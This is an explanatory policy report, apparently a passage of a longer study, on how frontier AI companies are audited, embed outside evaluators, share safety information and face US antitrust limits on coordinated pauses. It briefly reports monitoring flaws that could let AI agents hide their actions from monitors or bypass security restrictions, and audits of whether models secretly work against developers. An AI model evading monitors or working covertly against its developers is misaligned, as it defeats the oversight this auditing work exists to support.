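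One public seat on a board of 13 would rarely change a result. It would still give someone outside the industry access to the evidence, and a right to publish dissents would make that access useful. Several such seats could change results, but founders should be careful about counting them as independent. A director chosen by companies that use AI may side with the developers against a sudden shutdown, and an open-source director may side with them against a costly test. If these groups held two of the seven non-company seats in the earlier illustration, the six companies would often get the one extra vote they needed.

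## How members' conduct is tested and checked

Once an industry body adopts a rule, someone has to check whether members follow it. Checking takes several steps, and a company that controls even one of them can often decide what outsiders learn.

### One claim, from rule to correction

Developers let AI agents work inside company systems and use other software to monitor the agents. Signatories of the White House Accord promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). To show that it complies, a company might state that its monitoring catches agents that misbehave.

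Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, tested such monitoring at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, before the Accord existed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organization sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Both researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's premises, using company devices that never left the building.

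They found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI presumably didn't know about these flaws, so even an honest self-report would have left them out.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI then told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the correction relies on the company's word, as the original claim did. An industry body could cheaply address this by having the same assessors return after a month or two and publish whether the fixes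 work.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code. An audit of conduct checks whether the company keeps its promises, such as delaying a release after a bad test result.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against applying a sound finding about one part of a company to the whole. The assessor may examine the flagship product while an internal tool with broader permissions has far weaker controls. The company may also relax a filter or connect the model to new software a week after the test. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. Even if the public product is well protected, thieves may be able to copy the model from a poorly guarded research server. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

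A body that relied on pre-release review would miss most of this, since its members could pass every model test and still break the rules on internal use. Auditing conduct alone would not be enough either, because a company with orderly records and a conscientious safety team can still unknowingly build a dangerous model.

### From self-report to continuing access

Self-reporting is the weakest method because readers can only decide whether to believe a company's account of what it did. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns, as a warning about self-certification.

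Document review lets an outsider compare a company's public statements with its internal records. But the company usually chooses the records, and a written procedure may differ from what people do in practice. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report of 2025, it also got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions drew on this non-public evidence, so readers could see which parts they had to take on trust.

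Outside testers of a model produce new evidence instead of reading the company's. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents such tests as a way to confirm the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, or to add to the evidence for them. The tests give stronger evidence about a model than document review does, but may reveal less about the company's conduct. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access any user has, and assessments were one-off snapshots.

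An audit with staff interviews combines these methods with questions to the people who made the decisions. A release checklist may be fully ticked even though the safety team had only an afternoon to complete it, and an auditor is unlikely to discover that without asking someone on the team.

Continuing access is the strongest method because the assessor sees changes as they happen and the company can't prepare as it could for a single visit. But assessors who share an office with the staff for a year may come to adopt their assumptions.

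Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs | $300,000 to $600,000 |
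| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems in more depth; safety documents; staff in several departments | Problems in unsampled systems; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

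They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review at Anthropic among the first audits at AAL-1. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, but if investment starts soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

The proposal's many authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI companies. They know the work well but stand to benefit from more of it. One AAL-2 audit a year for each of the Forum's six members would cost about $6 million at the low end of the estimate. That is twice the Forum's revenue in its second year, but companies that spend billions on computing power could easily afford it.

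A joint exercise in early 2026 came closer to what an industry body might organize. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before answering, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR assessed whole companies and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model. Using one assessor for several companies makes their results easier to compare.

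### Whether the Forum checks its members

The Frontier Model Forum requires evidence of a safety record before it admits a company, but its membership page does not describe any later checks. The Forum words its conditions as things that "member firms must" do, so they may well apply for as long as a company belongs. If so, nobody is publicly responsible for checking that members still meet them.

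If a member disbanded the team that can delay a launch, it would no longer meet the condition on safety reviews, and the Forum might learn of this from news reports. The unpublished bylaws or membership agreement may provide for a review. The end of a member's three-year funding commitment would be a convenient time for one, because the company already has to decide then whether to stay.

The Forum has issued early best practices for outside assessments, which Brundage and colleagues consider a positive development, but members don't have to follow the practices. On the public evidence, membership shows at most that a company met the safety conditions when it joined, not that it still does.

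### The Accord's layers and dates

The Accord sets out more checks than the Forum has published, but leaves each company to run its own. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord is voluntary. It has four layers. First, controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and gets any problems fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the external assessor.

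The outside auditor's job is to check whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so a weak monitoring system that works as designed would pass. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish standards, which could fix this if the standards are demanding. For now, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single test method. Two companies could hire different auditors, set tests of very different difficulty, and both announce that they had passed.

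Under the dates agreed on 3 December 2026, the internal team and external auditor are due by 31 December, and the minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. CNA (2026) reports that each company is also to announce, by 31 December, a process for putting in place controls that monitor its models' alignment. By 31 January, each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

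The board committee commitment is worded more softly than the rest, so a company whose committee first met in March could say that it had aimed for January. The order is also a little awkward, because the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they need. The committees may hold their first meetings before any auditor has finished any work, so those meetings will probably review plans more than results. Hiring auditors early lets them point out a weak standard before the company adopts it, although they will then be checking rules they helped to write.

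None of the dates is for a public report. Under the Accord's text, the auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and no one has to publish anything.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would admit such assessors. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them access like an employee's. The programs that followed were quite different.

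Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that the design could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

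METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Outsiders could not have worked out METR's November figure for Anthropic's progress from public information, because the figure included unreleased models.

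Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators with different terms, and in October METR was the only organization in the top tier, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier.

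OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. It promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Assessor | Subject | Staff and time | Publication |
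|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |
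| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; end date not stated | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Not stated | Anthropic's approval needed |

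Critics' first complaint was that the four assessments are narrow. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring again, but the two have not settled the scope. Perhaps the most important criticism is thezvi's, that none of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. By that account, the program mostly tests models and the tools around them, with unusually good access, and leaves OpenAI's conduct largely unaudited. Apollo comes closest to examining conduct, since it will assess, among others, the claim that models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.

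The limits on talking to employees drew more anger. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's Slack, its internal staff chat system. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries a report by the broadcaster NPR, states that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, they must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who suspects that managers have hidden a bad result would be unlikely to come forward under that rule.

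Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a real protection, although readers would learn only that something is missing.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's account of the staff restrictions matches NPR's.

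Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticized the program. All had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. He called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The three may hold a grudge, but they know from the inside how such investigations work. OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi thinks the firings could make the remaining staff more cautious even with approved assessors.

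OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the program to the Accord.

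The program may well satisfy the Accord, which calls only for an independent assessment of whether controls work. It does not satisfy the ordinary meaning of Altman's pledge, because an employee can read the company chat and talk to colleagues without an escort. No standard exists, as OpenAI says, but Anthropic agreed to wider access a month earlier without one. An industry body could write minimum terms for both companies, covering private interviews, internal messages and the right to publish. METR had proposed some of these the day before Anthropic's announcement, calling for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

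### What a sample can miss

Even with an employee's access, assessors cannot read everything, so they will have to sample. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects assessors to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

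In a hypothetical example, a company carries out 40 training runs in a year, and two of them break a safety rule. An auditor picks eight runs at random and inspects them thoroughly enough to notice any breach.

The auditor misses both bad runs only if both are among the 32 it doesn't inspect. The chance that the first is among them is 32/40. If it is, the chance that the second is too is 31/39. Multiplying the two gives about 0.64, so the auditor has only about a 36% chance of finding at least one breach. A clean report would be weak evidence that the company followed the rule.

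Inspecting 20 runs raises the chance of finding a breach to 76%, and inspecting 27, about two-thirds of the total, raises it to 90%. If the company broke the rule in ten runs instead of two, the original sample of eight would include at least one breach 92% of the time. Small samples are therefore likely to catch frequent breaches but often miss isolated ones, and one bad training run could be enough to cause serious harm.

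The arithmetic also depends on the auditor choosing the runs. A company can reduce the chance of finding a bad run to zero if it chooses the runs itself and leaves out the bad ones, or if it omits them from the list of 40. An auditor can look for missing runs by comparing the computing power used by the listed runs with the total supplied by the company's machines. This is difficult to do well, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take such figures on trust.

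A sensible auditor would inspect the three largest runs, any run with a safety exception and a random selection of the rest. This would probably find more problems than a purely random selection for the same effort, as long as the company could not predict the random part.

AI can help investigators check more material, but it also makes mistakes. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". It seems safer to use AI to flag suspicious runs for a person to inspect than to trust it to clear the rest.

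### Who chooses, pays and accredits the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own assessors. A company has good reasons to care who reads its source code, but choosing its own assessor also lets it avoid whoever was hardest on a competitor. Unless a state law requires an audit, the company can let the contract lapse after an unwelcome report.

Payment creates a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after their auditors had missed or tolerated fraud, as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

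METR already avoids company money. It is funded by donations from individuals and foundations and by public institutions such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It previously accepted free computing credits from AI companies for its evaluation research, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges. It still depends on companies for access, which they can withdraw without affecting its budget. Donations are unlikely to pay for regular audits of every frontier developer.

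Anthropic requires that its evaluators own no shares in it and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet one of its early evaluation partners is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture may be too large to depend on this deal, but Faculty would be evaluating its owner's business partner.

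An industry body could pay auditors from a common fund and assign them to members by rotation. A member could reject one or two auditors for stated reasons, such as recent work for a rival, but could not keep rejecting auditors until it got a lenient one. Long funding commitments would make it harder for members to withhold money from the fund.

Someone also has to decide who is qualified to audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation program with several tiers and specialties, since a good biosafety assessor may know little about network security. They would have the auditors overseen by a non-profit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the non-profit's standards.

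The Standards Authority would reportedly accredit auditors without any government role. If so, an auditor that criticized Google or OpenAI would need to renew its accreditation with a body those companies had founded, which could discourage criticism. This risk would be smaller if independent members made accreditation decisions, published their reasons and could not remove an auditor while its report was pending.

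The dispute over publication is harder to settle because both sides have a legitimate concern. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI originally sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Sometimes a trade secret is also a danger. If a new training method makes a model both much cheaper and much harder to monitor, competitors would want to know about it, and the public has good reason to know too.

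Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. The public version should at least show where each cut is and what category it belongs to. METR's terms at Anthropic partly follow this approach. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR promised to describe openly the scope of its work and the limits on its access. But when METR calls a redaction excessive and Anthropic disagrees, readers can't judge who is right without seeing the missing text. An industry body could appoint someone to read it in confidence and decide.

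## Sharing information among competitors under antitrust law

When one company finds a fault in its model, its competitors' models may well have it too. A warning lets them fix the fault before someone exploits it, but may also reveal what the company is about to release. US antitrust law lets competitors exchange some of this information, and forbids some of the agreements that could follow from the exchange.

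### The Forum's agreement

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information, which only members could receive at that stage.

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
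- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on a suspected attacker's identity or methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Information about capabilities is the most commercially sensitive of these, because a report on a dangerous capability may reveal to competitors how good a developer's next model is, whereas a jailbreak reveals a flaw in a filter.

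Members do not have to share anything. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that all six members had joined a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The word "side" suggests a contract separate from the membership agreement. The full text is not public, but if sharing is optional, the binding clauses probably cover what recipients may do with the information. The agreement may therefore require less of members than their unanimous participation suggests.

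In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, questions that a student and an attacker might both ask. The update does not give the number of reports or an example of a fault that a recipient fixed. The jailbreak collections are the most convincing example, because a recipient can test them on its own models the same day.

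Outsiders can partly trace only one exchange, which happened before the agreement. Anthropic published several jailbreaks it had discovered, and the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies. The Forum has not published how much warning the researchers got or whether their companies changed their models.

A report can be delayed or stopped at several points. In a hypothetical case, a researcher at one member company finds a prompt that makes the company's model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Someone has to recognize that the agreement covers the finding, and a lawyer will probably check that the report doesn't reveal product plans. The company then decides whether to send the report, when, and in how much detail. The recipient tries the prompt on its own model and, if it works, looks for a fix.

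Before sending a finding, the company can hold back by treating it as an ordinary bug, describing the problem without including the prompt, or waiting until it has protected its own model. Waiting is sometimes reasonable, since every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But recipients can't tell a reasonable delay from a selfish one, because they don't yet know about the finding.

Companies have good reason to share a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, since they lose little by doing so and a competitor's accident could harm them too. They have much less reason to reveal an unreleased model's abilities. The examples in the Forum's update fit this pattern, since none is clearly a warning about an unreleased model.

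The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This would help most with faults that many models have in common, though each new participant could also leak a report.

### Using the Forum against model copying

*The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to use the Forum's channel for a new purpose, sharing information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. The report comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security research institute in Washington.

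The copying works by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. The companies object when competitors do it to their models on a large scale and against the terms of service. OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026.

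Meserole made a safety argument to Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copy's developer then releases it openly, criminals can use it without any company watching. The commercial argument is equally clear, since FDD notes that many leading Chinese models are cheaper than American ones or free.

The effort probably protects both the public and the companies' sales, and the balance depends on what information the companies share. Warning the other companies about someone who sends a model millions of questions about software vulnerabilities serves both purposes, while a warning about millions of questions on translating contracts mainly protects sales. A program concerned only with safety would also cover an American start-up that copied a model and dropped its safeguards, but the reported plan is aimed at China.

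It also stretches the agreement a little, because the category of threats covers unauthorized access, while a company that distills a model may be a paying customer that breaks the rules on how it may use the model's answers.

The companies also have to be careful about how they respond. If all three close every account on a shared list, a small firm listed by mistake loses three of its most important suppliers at once and could complain of a joint boycott. It would be safer to share the technical signs of distillation and let each company decide for itself about each customer. FDD adds that the companies might have to exchange large amounts of user data or information relevant to prices.

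Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to give a view on the effort. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes him calling it "certainly something that we monitor". Two months later, Meserole wrote in his testimony that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", so the companies apparently still lacked the clarity they wanted.

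### What US antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that delays its own model for its own reasons does not violate it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se" (in themselves), so courts don't consider justifications for them. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output usually fall into this group. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that such agreements are very likely to harm competition.

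Even under the rule of reason, a court may not accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition is good for buyers.

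Antitrust law gives standards bodies more latitude, because buyers benefit when products are comparable and work together. The limits are clearest in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. A private fire safety association published a model electrical code that many states and cities adopted as law. The code allowed steel pipes for electrical wiring, and Indian Head wanted it to allow plastic pipes too. An expert panel agreed. Before the association's annual meeting, Allied Tube and other steel interests signed up 230 new members to vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

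The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. Allied Tube also argued that it had been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows. The Court disagreed, because people with a financial interest in the result had used their votes in a private body, and the standard had hurt plastic pipes in the market independently of any law. The Court reasoned that standard-setting deserves lenient treatment only if its procedures keep members from biasing it against competing products.

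This matters for the Standards Authority because the White House reportedly wanted the companies to settle standards before the government went further. If a legislature later copies those standards, the founders cannot count on their earlier votes being protected as lobbying. Following the bylaws exactly might not protect them either.

Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must judge standards developers' work on standards by the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also limit its liability to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times the loss. To qualify, the body's procedures must provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The protection doesn't cover the body's participating companies, which have more money to pay damages.

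A board made up only of the founders' employees would probably have trouble showing a balance of interests. Independent directors and seats for open-source developers would therefore help the Standards Authority legally as well as politically.

### Vulnerabilities, tests and certificates

Sharing information about a vulnerability carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts such information with prices, output, costs and strategic plans, which the 2014 statement did not make safe to exchange. A jailbreak prompt resembles a cyber threat indicator, but a report that it works on a model due out in March also includes a release date, which the sender should leave out.

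A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust liability. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House included an extension to 2035 in its version of the annual defense bill, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own by early November. Even if Congress renews the law, it may not cover sharing a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a virus, because such a prompt is not really an attack on a computer system.

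Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. A person familiar with the matter said the proposal had also been added to the defense bill, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Agreeing on a common test is somewhat riskier, though a court would normally apply the rule of reason. Customers gain from results they can compare. An antitrust problem arises if the test measures how closely a model resembles the founders' models, for example by requiring a remote off switch, which even a harmless open-weight model can't have.

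A shared test can also become a maximum. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required, although they had been allowed to develop the emissions technology together. AI companies would run a similar risk if they agreed not to test beyond the common standard. The charter of a standards body should state that its tests are a minimum and that any member may do more.

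Refusing to certify a competitor's model is riskier still, because the competitor has an obvious loss to sue over. In 1982 the Supreme Court held a standards body, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though the society as a whole had gained nothing. People connected with the leading maker of a boiler safety device had helped produce an official letter suggesting that a newcomer's device was unsafe, and the maker's salespeople showed it to customers.

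Suppose the Standards Authority refuses to certify a Cohere model, and banks then stop buying it. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Aidan Gomez of Cohere has already complained that safety rules could preserve the leaders' advantage. The Authority's best defense would be a published test, the same pass mark for its founders, assessors with no link to a competitor, and an appeal to someone who had not made the first decision. Cohere would have a weak case if its model had failed a test that was also difficult for the founders' own models, but a much better one if employees of Google and OpenAI had voted on the result.

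### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement to slow development carries the most legal risk of these acts, because in form it limits output. Hassabis's July proposal would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown if the situation were serious enough, but under federal oversight, which could make a large legal difference. In 1975, for instance, the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix their members' commissions because the SEC had authority over the rates and was actively reviewing them.

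As reported, the Standards Authority would have no such agency above it, so the same clause in its charter would simply be an agreement among competitors. Quiet encouragement from the White House would not protect it from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing plan gave the companies no immunity.

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme called coordinated pausing. As Felstead summarizes it, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the other developers are told. They stop work on similar models while the dangerous capability is investigated and reduced, and everyone resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

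Suppose company A finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. A stops training it, and B and C stop training their comparable models. This removes A's main reason to hide the result, which is that B and C would overtake it. But B and C lose months because of a test they didn't fail, and they will want to argue that their models aren't comparable. Company D, which is a year behind, keeps working and catches up.

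Felstead finds that the legal risk differs between versions of the scheme and rises with the level of commitment. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court might hold the agreement illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output. A body that assigned auditors and required its members to obey them would be much like this intermediate version.

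Felstead also points out that a pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other participants, verification and a penalty for cheating, but that each of these is also evidence of an agreement. Lawyers would therefore be most comfortable with a pause that is too loose for anyone to rely on.

On the other side, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a restriction that competitors reasonably need for a legitimate joint project. Clubic also quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies hurt themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented a joint effort on safety protocols, with later releases as a consequence.

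Lawrence's argument seems stronger for a pause after a failed test than for a general agreement to improve models more slowly. The failed test identifies a particular danger and the thresholds show when the pause ends, so a court could see what the pause is for. A general slowdown has no such endpoint, and companies could prolong it to save money.

A court may soon have to consider how antitrust law applies to coordination among AI companies. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public",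 and relies on executives' public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents.

The plaintiffs still have to show that there was a deal. Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay and other executives agreed with him, but they could do so without promising to act. OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks is more useful to the plaintiffs, although that work concerned safety standards. No ruling in the case was known as of 4 December 2026.

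Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this in their complaint as proof that the companies knew the risk. Unfortunately, this could discourage companies from asking the government for permission, since their lawyers will advise against it if asking counts against them in court.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, NDTV Profit reports. He compared their work with the airline industry, where competitors have long helped each other prevent accidents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that he had also promised to build voluntary standards "with or without government support".

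Lehane and Amodei may disagree less than they seem to. Lehane was talking about coordination on safety, most of which resembles the vulnerability reports and common tests that the law already tolerates. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei as asking that competitors be allowed to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Airlines share reports of engine failures, but they can't legally agree to fly fewer planes. Lehane's comparison therefore supports the standards body but gives little support to a slowdown.

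Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

Officials have been skeptical of an exemption but open to cooperation. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC remained suspicious of the companies' motives. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division in September, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concrete concern, and the department was considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's account of all three suggests the companies could get a good deal of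 reassurance about sharing information but hardly any about coordinating the pace of development.

The agencies have made this harder by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines in February 2026. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter, comments closed in May and no replacement followed. As of 4 December 2026, neither agency was known to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation.

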